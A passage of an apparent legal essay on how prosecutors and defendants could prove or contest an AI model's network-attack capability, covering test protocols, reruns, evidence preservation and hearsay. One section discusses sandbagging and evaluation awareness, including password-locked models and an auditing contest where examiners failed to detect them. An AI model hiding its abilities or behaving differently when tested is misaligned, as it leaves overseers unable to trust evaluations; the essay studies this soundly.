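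In the first test with the switch in the unmarked position, the expert used military-grade ammunition, and the rifle fired one round. Later he used civilian-grade ammunition and this time held the trigger down, and the rifle fired all twenty rounds in the magazine. A jury convicted Olofson of knowingly transferring a machine gun, and the judge sentenced him to thirty months in prison.

Olofson had asked for the firearms bureau's testing procedures before the trial, and the judge had refused. On appeal he argued that if the expert had broken those procedures by changing the ammunition, the jury might have concluded that someone had manipulated the tests to reverse the first result. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument and affirmed the conviction. It held that the definition of a machine gun doesn't require compliance with the bureau's procedures, a particular grade of ammunition, or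 automatic fire on the first test. It added that Olofson's lawyer had already questioned the expert at length about the ammunition and the procedures, and that the expert had admitted that the first test failed.

A prosecutor in the payroll case would rely heavily on this. If the offence concerns what the model can do, two successes with a simple harness and twelve with a better one are consistent, and it doesn't matter that the better result came second. The jury can hear about both results and decide.

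The analogy has limits. Ordinary owners buy civilian ammunition, so it is most like software that customers already use with the model. A harness that took the testers months to write is more like new parts. Ammunition also adds nothing to a rifle's mechanism, while a harness that selects the next machine to attack handles part of the attacker's work. And the prosecution in *Olofson* could rely on Kiernicki, who had fired the bursts himself with the rifle as Olofson lent it. The expert's test confirmed what an ordinary user had already seen, whereas in the payroll case no customer has seen the model show the alleged capability.

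Olofson also wanted the judge to define "automatically" with a footnote from *Staples*, which describes a weapon that keeps firing until its user releases the trigger or the ammunition runs out. Marquette Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week* (2009) suggests that this definition might have led to his acquittal, since his rifle jammed after three or four rounds. The Seventh Circuit held that the footnote only explained how the Supreme Court was using its terms. It read "automatically" in the statute to mean that one pull of the trigger sets off a self-acting mechanism that fires the extra shots.

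On that reading, it made no difference why the rifle *stopped*. A defendant could still argue that it fired more than one round only because of a malfunction. Olofson's expert testified to that, but the jury didn't believe him. Both arguments have equivalents in an AI trial. A model that takes over three machines and then loses track of the task is like the rifle that jams, and whether that is enough depends on whether the offence requires a finished attack. If the model got through only because the testers had left a password on its first machine, its success is like the malfunction and doesn't prove the ability.

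The trial judge had also kept Olofson's expert out of the courtroom while the government's expert testified. The appeal court upheld that too, because Olofson hadn't shown the judge why his expert's presence was essential. In a dispute about elicitation, the defence would want its expert to hear how the prosecution's expert explains her set-up. The defence lawyer should be ready to tell the judge which points only a specialist would catch.

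### The company that barely tried

The prosecutor has the opposite problem when the company offers its own low score. Suppose the company ran ten tests, each with a simple harness and a budget of two million tokens, and the model failed all ten. She can question the company's expert about AISI's findings on budgets and ARC Prize's on harnesses, and ask why the company didn't try the settings it recommends to customers. She can also cite *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, in which AISI reports work with Irregular and warns that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models.

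This cross-examination may discredit the company's test without proving that the model can attack a network. Showing that the testing was poor might be enough in a civil dispute over a developer's duty to test, but in a criminal trial the prosecutor still needs her own result showing that the model has the capability.

A poor test helps a prosecutor more in proving what the company knew than in proving what the model can do. If the company spent $5 an attempt and knew that spending more would probably change the result, it arguably had "reason to know" what its model could do. An email about not wanting the result in writing might prove that the company deliberately avoided finding out, though an email about keeping the budget low to save money wouldn't.

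A model may also score low because it held back, which researchers call sandbagging. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model picks up signs that it is being tested and behaves differently. AISI has found that models can sometimes sandbag when researchers prompt them to. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so without detection when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Because researchers asked for the behavior in both cases, neither finding shows that a model held back in a company's ordinary test.

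In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether examiners could catch a sandbagging model by setting up a contest between two teams. One team trained five copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. It taught two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that these two still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The second team had to pick out the sandbaggers.

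With 160 hours of work, the examiners classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further on a few worked examples, they got two of the five right, slightly fewer than random guessing would average.

Extra training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

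Other experiments mostly agree that further training recovers hidden abilities better than prompting does. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few good examples often recovered locked abilities, even when the examples came from a narrower field. Taylor and colleagues found that training on examples from tests where their models weren't sandbagging did not help, perhaps because one team had designed the models to defeat the other. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on models with hidden abilities, including a new kind of model they had built to resist elicitation. Better prompts recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only further training worked on the resistant models.

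A low score from prompting alone gives the company only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A score that stays low after further training on examples of the task is much better evidence, so the prosecutor is likely to ask whether the company tried that training.

The contest gives prosecutors a reason not to tell the jury that the model was sandbagging. An expert who infers sandbagging from suspicious-looking transcripts is using much the same method that led to false accusations against all three honest models, and the defence would ask the judge to exclude her opinion under Rule 702. The prosecutor usually doesn't need that opinion. If the offence concerns what the model can do, the expert can train it on one worked example and run the test again, without explaining why the earlier score was low. The defence will say that the example taught the model the skill, and the honest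 models that improved give that argument some support. But one example is very little training for an attack that takes dozens of steps.

Neither side can draw a reliable error rate for network attacks from the contest, because it involved ten models (including those from a practice round), one team of examiners, and questions with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in a model trained to respond to a password than in one that underperforms for some other reason.

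Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI named it as the main limitation of its September test, because Astra may have behaved differently once it noticed signs of a simulation. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that, after an earlier exercise in which agents attacked real systems, AISI couldn't be certain how far the agents had believed the scenario was fictional. A model that treats an exercise as a game may attack more freely than it otherwise would. This is a good defence to a claim about propensity but a poor one to a claim about capability, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, even if it thought it was playing a game.

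### Writing the protocol before the test

Much of this argument is about choices that testers made after seeing some results. They could avoid it by writing an elicitation protocol, a document that fixes the method before the first scored run. In the payroll case it would specify:

- the snapshot, and which safeguards are on;
- the harness, and whether the testers may improve it along the way;
- the token budget and the number of runs;
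- whether they may train the model further, and on how many examples;
- the weaker model they will test in the same harness;
- the rule for stopping.

The protocol should also separate the search for a good set-up from the measurement. Suppose the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time whatever the prompt, and the testers try twenty prompts with ten runs each. There is about a 62 per cent chance that the model will succeed six times or more with at least one prompt, and that prompt's score would be at least double the true rate. The testers should instead choose the best prompt, run the test forty more times with it, and report only those runs. This matters mainly if the charge requires the model to succeed reliably.

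A test protocol dated before testing began would restrain testers who wanted a high score. It would also restrain a company that wanted a low one, provided someone outside the company had agreed to the testing budget. But it would not establish whether the set-up it describes is the right one for the offence. For example, a protocol that requires safeguards to be turned off will produce a clear result about a version of the model that no customer had.

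A fixed test method can also understate what a model can do. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and that AISI acknowledges the limit holds models back. A protocol written for last year's models would probably understate this year's in the same way. Testers could report results for the agreed token budget first and for a larger one separately, labelling each clearly.

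Taylor and colleagues note that a bad actor could train a model to defeat dangerous-capability tests. Publishing every detail, including the exact tasks, would make that much easier. An independent body could instead hold the tasks, sealed and dated, until the trial, as with the sensitive details of biology tests.

After *Olofson*, breaking the protocol wouldn't by itself defeat the prosecution, because the jury decides whether the model has the ability, however the testers brought it out. It would, though, give the defence good questions for cross-examination. Legislatures could give a protocol more force by making the test result part of the offence, as drink-driving laws do when they set a limit for alcohol in the blood. The jury would then decide whether the testers had followed the protocol and what the score was. The argument about how hard to push a model would move to the regulator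 who wrote the protocol, and developers would have a reason to lobby for a small testing budget.

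## Repeating the test: variation, retired models and access for the defence

A written protocol also lets somebody else run the test again, and the company's lawyer in the payroll case will want that to happen before the trial. She can ask for three different things:

- **A rerun.** Her expert takes the prosecution's software and the same snapshot and makes forty fresh attempts.
- **An independent repetition.** Another team builds its own version of the test and tries it on the same snapshot.
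- **A second method.** Somebody looks for the same ability in a different way, for example by setting the model to attack a real office network whose owner has agreed to it.

A rerun can show whether the twelve successes were a fluke, but it repeats any fault in the software. An independent repetition should expose that fault. Both teams may still have built networks that are easier to attack than any real one, and only a different method would reveal that. A witness who says that other testers "replicated" the result should have to explain what those testers repeated.

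### The same software and the same snapshot

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and testers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, when the model should always pick the most likely token, small differences in how the servers do their arithmetic can make two runs of the same prompt produce different outputs.

A rerun will therefore rarely match the original exactly. If the payroll model's true success rate is 30 per cent, forty attempts would produce between 7 and 18 successes about 96 per cent of the time, so a defence expert who gets nine has not refuted the original result.

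Results on a single task vary even more. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two models made ten attempts at each of 79 small hacking problems from a set called Intercode. One model passed some attempts and failed others on 45 of the problems, and the other did so on 39. A single attempt at any of those problems would not have reliably predicted the result of the next.

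The defence can check some things without running the model, by rereading the logs and redoing the calculations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its analysis code and raw data, which makes this possible for METR's time horizons.

In 2026 METR found a mistake in its own code for that analysis. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and knows or estimates how long each task takes a person. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The code contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat, which lengthened the strongest models' estimated time horizons. METR removed the penalty on 3 March, which cut recent models' estimates by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions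 on time horizon results* (2026).

A rerun with METR's code would have reproduced the mistake perfectly. Somebody had to question the formula.

Other reasonable choices change the estimates further. With the corrected code, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, that falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tried counting every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. This improved the model's record, but the 12-hour estimate fell to nine hours, because the model's occasional failures on trivial tasks had been flattening the curve. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this and often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction. One of the researchers behind the measure had already complained, in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), that many people overstate its precision.

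Suppose an offence covered models with a time horizon above ten hours. Opus 4.6 would exceed that limit when measured on all the tasks but not on the private ones alone, so a careful expert couldn't tell the jury she was sure the offence covered it. A prosecutor has a stronger case if the charge depends on whether the model completed a particular task, because correcting the curve doesn't change the logged record of what the model did.

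### When several laboratories test one model

The best evidence on independent repetition comes from government institutes, although they mostly tested harmless abilities. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, even though the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples in the prompt.

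The three teams exchanged code and logs and found the cause. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

British testers scored the model at 73.3 per cent on a reading test, Singaporean testers at 77.5 and American testers at 82.7. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. No bug explained the gap, and each score was right for its set-up.

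A defence expert given only the prosecution's score and a summary of its method could not have found the mathematics error. She would have reported a different number, and the jury could not have told whether one team had made a mistake or the two had made different choices.

The institutes' network ran two more exercises. One, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led, compared results across languages and compared AI graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third exercise, which Seah and colleagues report, tested AI agents and is the closest to the payroll case. In its fraud and data-leak tests, AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. Changing the grader can therefore change a score even if the model stays the same.

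For the hacking tests, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, starting from the same settings and then varying the prompts, tools, temperature and token limits. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing one of the tools made a significant difference. The choice of test mattered most. One of the models succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at Intercode, but in only about a tenth at Cybench, a set of professional-level problems. An expert who concluded from Intercode alone that the model was good at hacking would have reached a very different conclusion using Cybench.

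The institutes also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one problem gave the name of a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and that mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of similar problems with the test machines appeared in the logs of 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. If the defence's repetition of the payroll test fails, the prosecution's expert should look for this kind of fault before conceding anything.

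Even the exercise's report is inconsistent about the effect of temperature. In its statistical analysis, higher temperatures worsened Model E's performance but not Model F's, while its closing list of findings reverses the two models. The error is probably in the closing list, because the detailed results agree with the analysis, but a cross-examiner would still point out the inconsistency.

A prosecutor should be careful about citing these exercises as confirmation by many governments. The institutes were studying test methods, not checking one another's findings, and taking part didn't always involve running a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the roles of all ten member institutes and found that those leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks for the third exercise, but the review found no record of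 it running a model in any exercise. Adan and colleagues count being able to run and repeat a test as a condition of independent evaluation, and writing some of the tasks doesn't meet it.

### What to keep

Testers often can't share what others would need to repeat a test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate the results, because testers may have used a private version of the model, a private harness or private tasks. Keeping tasks secret can be sensible, since published tasks end up in training data and spoil the test.

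Delay also makes the test harder to repeat, because a company may update a product without notice or withdraw the old snapshot altogether. A criminal trial can easily begin two years after a model's release, and customers may have moved through several newer models by then.

Companies can solve much of this cheaply. They can record a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short string that changes if anybody alters the file, so that an expert can later confirm she has the same weights. An outside tester who reaches the model only over the internet can't compute the hash, so the company has to supply it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

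A rerun is possible only if somebody has kept the model's weights, the software that runs it, any filters that were active, the harness, an image of the practice network, the grader and the complete logs. If another company's model did the grading, that model may be withdrawn too.

### When the state loses the evidence

American constitutional law gives defendants little help once evidence is gone. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), police had tested drunk-driving suspects with a breath machine and hadn't kept breath samples for the suspects to retest, though this was technically possible. The Supreme Court held that the state must preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before the loss and the defendant can't get comparable evidence by other reasonable means. Neither condition was met, because the samples would probably have confirmed the readings, and the suspects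 could inspect the machine, check its calibration records and question the officer.

A prosecutor would use the same reasoning if the payroll testers had lost their copy of the snapshot. The prosecutor would argue that a retest would probably have hurt the company, because the model had succeeded twelve times, and that the defence still has the logs and the harness. The defence's best reply is that California had checked and approved its breath machines, but nobody has established how well the mock-up predicts attacks on real offices, so the logs are a weaker substitute for the snapshot.

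*Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) is harsher on defendants. Police investigating the sexual assault of a ten-year-old boy failed to refrigerate his clothing, and the samples on it deteriorated. Experts testified that timely tests might have cleared the defendant, Larry Youngblood. The Court held that losing evidence that is only *potentially* useful doesn't violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. In 2000, newer DNA tests on a surviving swab showed that Youngblood was innocent.

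In *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), the Court applied the bad-faith rule even though the defendant had asked for the evidence before the police destroyed it. The evidence was a bag of white powder that four tests had identified as cocaine. If a government laboratory deletes a snapshot under its ordinary storage policy, the defence will probably lose a federal due-process claim.

Some states give defendants more protection. Tennessee's courts, under *State v. Ferguson* (1999), weigh the degree of negligence, the importance of the missing evidence and the strength of the remaining evidence. English judges can stop a prosecution if the loss makes a fair trial impossible, or if the authorities behaved so badly that trying the defendant would be unfair.

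All these rules concern evidence that the state lost, so they give no direct remedy when a private developer retires a model on its own schedule. A developer that deletes the snapshot to obstruct an investigation into itself commits a separate federal crime, and the prosecutor can ask the jury to infer that it had something to hide.

### The proposed duty to keep weights after an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to act after an AI incident, for example by shutting a system down. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records that a system sends back about its own operation. Companies that broke these emergency provisions could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

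Ted Lieu's office, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), describes a requirement to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records. The bill's text is narrower, because the duty to preserve starts only when the Secretary issues an order, and a company could have 15 days to report the incident. The bill sets no period for keeping the weights, doesn't mention the harness or filters, and gives an accused person no access to any of this material.

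The definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the forty payroll runs could never trigger the duty. The Hugging Face break-in is debatable because it began during a benchmark, but the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. On 6 August Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill, according to his office's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

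### Half of the official sample

Food and drug law has a better rule for retesting. Under 21 U.S.C. 372(b), when federal inspectors collect a sample of a food, drug or cosmetic for analysis, the government must on request give part of it to anyone named on the label, to the owner, or to their lawyer or agent. The FDA can make reasonable exceptions to this duty. The regulations generally tell inspectors to take at least twice as much as the analysis needs.

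A similar rule for AI would require testers to preserve the snapshot on the day they test it and let the accused test it too. In one way a snapshot suits the rule better than a jar of pills, because testing doesn't use it up. The cost needn't be a serious obstacle. A typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardened network cost $168, so forty attempts would cost about $6,700.

Giving the defence a copy of the weights can be dangerous. If the model could attack networks, the defence expert would have to guard the weights as carefully as the laboratory did. A judge could instead keep the saved model in a secure facility, where the expert could test it with her own tasks and harness. The facility would need to keep her results from the prosecution until the defence decided to use them.

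Legislators shouldn't copy the list of people entitled to a sample, though. The person named on the label corresponds to the developer, which probably has the weights already. A defendant who isn't the developer would need the right to a sample much more.

### Who can still run the model

An accused developer that kept its snapshot of the model can run the payroll test a hundred times in private. Under the federal rules, it generally has to hand over results only if it plans to use them at trial or to call the person who produced them to testify on the subject. The jury might therefore see only the most favourable results. The prosecutor can ask the company's expert how many times she ran the test. The prosecution can also get the snapshot for its own expert, since a grand jury can subpoena it and companies have no privilege against self-incrimination.

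An executive who has left the company is in a much worse position. Suppose prosecutors charge the former head of research while the company cooperates to avoid charges itself. He can't log in, and his former colleagues may have good reason not to help. Federal discovery rules let him inspect important items the government holds, but it doesn't hold the weights if its testers reached the model only over the internet. He can ask the judge for a subpoena against the company, which will object that its weights are valuable and dangerous. Letting his expert test the model on the company's own computers, under supervision, would answer most of that objection.

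A downstream deployer, a business that builds a product on another company's model, has its own harness and customer records but usually doesn't have the model's weights. It may learn of the investigation after the developer has withdrawn the snapshot. Its lawyer should write to the developer that day and ask it to preserve the model and its settings. If the developer has already deleted them, the deployer's best evidence may be its own logs of what the product did for customers.

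Courts have sometimes treated retesting as a matter of basic fairness. In *Barnard v. Henderson* (1975), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, held that a murder defendant should have been allowed to have his own expert examine the bullet, because experts could disagree about it. An executive or deployer could make the same argument about a model snapshot. The argument is strongest when the government's expert can still use the model and the defence's can't.

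### When a failed repetition should keep the evidence out

The judge should exclude the evidence if the testers kept only the total of twelve successes and no logs, because nobody can check the scoring and the expert doesn't have the data that Rule 702 requires. The judge should also exclude the forty runs if the expert can't tie them to the snapshot in the charge, unless other evidence shows that the tested version and the snapshot had the same ability.

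A complete failure to reproduce the result is also serious. Suppose a rerun with the same software and the same snapshot produces no successes in forty attempts. Even if the true rate were 17 per cent, the bottom of the original interval, this would happen in fewer than one in a thousand reruns. Something must have changed, or the first test was faulty, and a prosecutor who can't explain the difference hasn't shown that the method is reliable. If the prosecution could give the defence supervised access but refuses, the judge can exclude the results under the discovery rules, even if they are scientifically sound.

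The judge can sometimes exclude one number and admit the rest of the expert's evidence. If a correction like METR's lowers an estimate below the statutory threshold, the expert should no longer offer that estimate as proof that the model crossed the threshold, but she can still describe the tasks the model completed.

Most other failures only weaken the evidence. The jury can hear that a rerun produced nine successes, or that an independent team's harness produced fewer, and decide whether the difference matters. If two methods give conflicting results, as the virology questions and the laboratory trial did, the judge should limit the expert's testimony to what her own test measured.

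A retired snapshot is one of these lesser failures if the logs and software survive and the government didn't delete the snapshot in bad faith. The defence could ask the judge to tell jurors that they may infer that evidence the government lost would have helped the accused, though Youngblood's jurors convicted him after hearing a similar instruction.

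## Using the developer's own assessments as evidence

If nobody can run the payroll model any more, the most useful evidence left may be what the company wrote about it. Suppose prosecutors have the system card and an internal report by one of the company's engineers. In the system card, the company wrote that it was treating the model as high-risk because it couldn't rule out that the model could attack office networks. The engineer recorded four successes in thirty runs of a similar test and concluded that the model could break into a small office network. She emailed her report to the head of research a week before the release.

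The prosecutor wants to use the developer's assessments to prove both that the model had the capability and that the developer knew it did. Judges are much more willing to accept them as proof of the developer's knowledge.

### How a company's words come in

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. That objection has little force when the statement is a company's own, so the federal rules let a prosecutor use a company's statements against it. Under *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*, these include anything the company said or adopted as true, anything said by a person it authorised to speak on the subject, and anything an employee said, while employed there, about a matter within the scope of the job.

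The system card is admissible against the company because the company published it, and the engineer's report is admissible because testing models was her job. Older courts often required proof that the employee had authority to speak for the firm. *Agent Admissions*, a treatise chapter, gives the example of a lorry driver who apologises after a crash and says he shouldn't have been drinking. Those courts would have excluded his statement from a case against his employer, but it is admissible under the modern rule.

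An employee's statement can be admissible against the company even if the employee has no first-hand knowledge of what it describes. *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center, Inc* (Eighth Circuit, 1978) was a civil suit over a wolf that had allegedly attacked a child. Kenneth Poos, an employee who kept the wolf at his home, hadn't seen what happened but left a note for the centre's president saying that it had bitten a child. The court held that the jury should have seen the note. By the same reasoning, if a sales director emails a customer that the model "can break into anything", the prosecutor can use the email against the company even if the director has never opened a log, though the jury may give it little weight.

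A party can't use the rule to offer its own statements, as teaching notes from Indiana University point out, so the company can't use it to give the jury a reassuring system card. It would have to call somebody who did the tests, or rely on the exception for business records. That exception covers records that a knowledgeable person makes near the time of the events, as a regular practice of the business, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement, which he gave in an interview with the railway after an accident, as a business record, because its main use was in litigation. Prosecutors could make the same argument against a system card that lawyers had rewritten with a lawsuit in mind.

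If the prosecutor reads out part of a document, the company can use Rule 106 to insist that the jury hear any other part that in fairness belongs with it, even over a hearsay objection.

### An admission that is also an expert opinion

Even if the engineer's conclusion is admissible under the hearsay rule, it can still be excluded under Rule 702. The closest precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Holmes* (2025), about the blood-testing company Theranos. A jury had convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, partly by overstating what its testing machine, the Edison, could do. Kingshuk Das, a laboratory director, had reviewed two years of the machine's quality-control data. The resulting report concluded that there was "a possible patient impact" for every Edison test the laboratory had reported.

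Prosecutors argued that the report was an admission by Theranos, and by extension by Holmes, rather than expert testimony. The court held that Rule 702 applied to the extent that prosecutors used Das's conclusions to prove the machine was unreliable, because he had reached them by analysing data with specialised knowledge. It still upheld the conviction because Das would easily have qualified as an expert, several other employees had described the same faults, and Holmes had never asked for a hearing on the reliability of his methods.

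By contrast, the court held that Erika Cheung's testimony required no expertise. Cheung, who had joined Theranos straight from college, ran the quality checks and told the jury in the separate trial of Holmes's deputy, Ramesh Balwani, that the machine kept failing them. The court adopted the trial judge's comparison to a toaster that keeps burning bread. The payroll engineer could likewise describe four runs in which the model reported the secret string. But her conclusion that the model could break into a real office would require expertise, as Das's conclusions did.

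Prosecutors in other parts of the country could still try the argument that failed in *Holmes*, because the drafters of the hearsay rules meant a party's own statements to be exempt from the usual limits on opinion as well as the need for first-hand knowledge. But it would be reckless to build a case on that argument. The error in *Holmes* was harmless because there was so much other evidence, whereas the engineer's report might be the main evidence in the payroll case. It would be safer to call her as an expert and let the defence challenge her methods before the trial.

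She may not be a willing witness. If she testifies that she never really thought the model could attack an office, she will contradict her own report. Until recently, jurors could generally treat an earlier contradictory statement as proof only if she had made it under oath. Otherwise, they could use it only to judge her credibility. An amendment that the Supreme Court (2026) adopted in April, effective 1 December, drops the oath requirement. The prosecutor can now ask the jury to believe the report instead of her testimony, though the judge may still ask whether the report's methods meet Rule 702.

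### The company and the executive

If prosecutors also charge the head of research, the system card doesn't count as his statement just because it is the company's. In the wolf case, the centre's board discussed the bite at a meeting Poos didn't attend, and the minutes were admissible against the centre but not against him, according to LexPlug's *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center*.

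To use the engineer's report against the head of research as his own admission, the prosecutor has to connect it to him personally. He probably adopted the report if he replied "Agreed, but we ship on Monday", but probably not if he replied "Thanks, will read". Some courts also treat a subordinate as her boss's agent if she worked directly under him, as the Second Circuit did in *Zaken v. Boerer* (1992).

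Under the business-records exception to the hearsay rule, a developer's log of thirty test runs can be admitted against any defendant, not only the developer, if the company's engineers routinely write up their tests. The defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses usually won't keep the log out, because the engineer wrote it to inform a release decision and not for use at a trial.

The prosecutor has an easier route if she only wants to prove what the defendant knew. The email isn't hearsay if she offers it to show that he received a warning, whether or not the warning was right. If he asks, the judge must tell the jury to use it only for that purpose. In the *Holmes* case, Theranos received a damning report from the federal agency that inspects laboratories in January 2016, after Holmes had made the alleged misstatements to investors. The appeals court still accepted that the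 report helped to show what she had known earlier. The trial judge had told jurors to use it only as evidence of her state of mind, and that breaking laboratory regulations didn't make her guilty.

That inference worked because employees had been warning her about the machine all along. It would be much weaker against an AI executive if the alarming result came after the release, from a harness that did not exist when he approved the model.

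### What the company must hand over

A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, and the people who hold its records can't use their own privilege to keep those records from a grand jury. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president of two small companies argued that handing over their books would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, but barred prosecutors from telling the jury that he had produced the records. Jurors may still hear that the company produced them, and if the defendant held a prominent position there, they may infer that he knew what the records contained.

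That inference is natural at a company run by one man and his family, but weak at a laboratory that produces hundreds of test reports a month, where the prosecutor would do better with the email.

Legal privilege lets companies withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that this covers what employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A developer therefore can't keep its test results secret by copying in its lawyers. Having the lawyers commission the tests doesn't help much either. After a data breach, Capital One had its law firm direct a security company's investigation, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have needed one anyway. Developers test models before every major release, so the same reasoning applies to their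 test reports.

Where privilege applies, it belongs to the company. If the company decides to cooperate, it can give prosecutors the lawyers' notes of their interview with the head of research, even if he objects.

English law differs on two of these points. A company there does have a privilege against self-incrimination, though it generally doesn't cover documents that already existed when the authorities asked for them. Section 117 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 makes business documents admissible against any defendant if the person who supplied the information had personal knowledge of it, so the argument that the report wasn't his helps an English executive less.

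### Fixing the model afterwards

Suppose the company adds a filter against network attacks a month after the release. The prosecutor would want to argue to the jury that nobody builds a filter against something a model can't do. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, as published by U.S. Courts, forbids using measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely as proof of culpable conduct or a product defect. The rule is meant to let people repair things without giving evidence to their opponents.

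The protection applies only to proof of fault or defects, so a prosecutor may be able to introduce the filter to show what the company knew. It also doesn't cover measures that the company had no real choice about. Theranos eventually voided every patient result from the Edison, and Holmes said it did so out of an abundance of caution. The trial judge admitted the evidence, implicitly finding that the decision wasn't voluntary. G2 Intelligence's *Balwani loses bid to bar incriminating evidence from fraud trial* reports that Das thought the inspectors' directive required the voiding. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the evidence could support either view and let the finding stand.

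On that approach, a developer that withdraws a model voluntarily is probably protected, while one that does so under a government order isn't. Many cases will fall between these. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. If a policy calls for a filter once a model reaches a certain level, a prosecutor could argue that the law compelled the filter. The company would answer that the filter was voluntary because it wrote the policy itself.

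Rule 407 may not apply to an offence of simply releasing a capable model, because the rule assumes an earlier injury or harm and there may not have been one. It probably doesn't cover the investigation that leads to a fix either. The Ninth Circuit left that question open in *Holmes*, but the First Circuit had held in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992) that a manufacturer's own inquiry into a fire wasn't a remedial measure. If the payroll company discovered while building its filter that the model had always been able to attack networks, the prosecutor could probably use that discovery but not the filter.

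### What "cannot rule out" proves

Developers' published assessments are more tentative than a prosecutor would like. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk when it released the system in July 2025, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It made a similar precautionary decision about hacking for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In August it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for hacking, and on 1 September it classified Astra as Critical.

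Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In 2026 Anthropic found that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

These statements differ a good deal as evidence of what a model can do. "Cannot rule out" is close to worthless for that purpose, because it describes the limits of the company's testing. A company can be justified in using that label even when it thinks the model probably lacks the capability. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *C* the cost of adding unnecessary safeguards, and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. Adding safeguards makes sense when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is fifty times *C*, the company should add them whenever it puts the probability above 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

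The same calculation gives a much higher threshold for a verdict. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a juror should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. So if a company and a juror both thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the payroll model could attack a real office, the company would be right to apply the label and the juror would be right to acquit.

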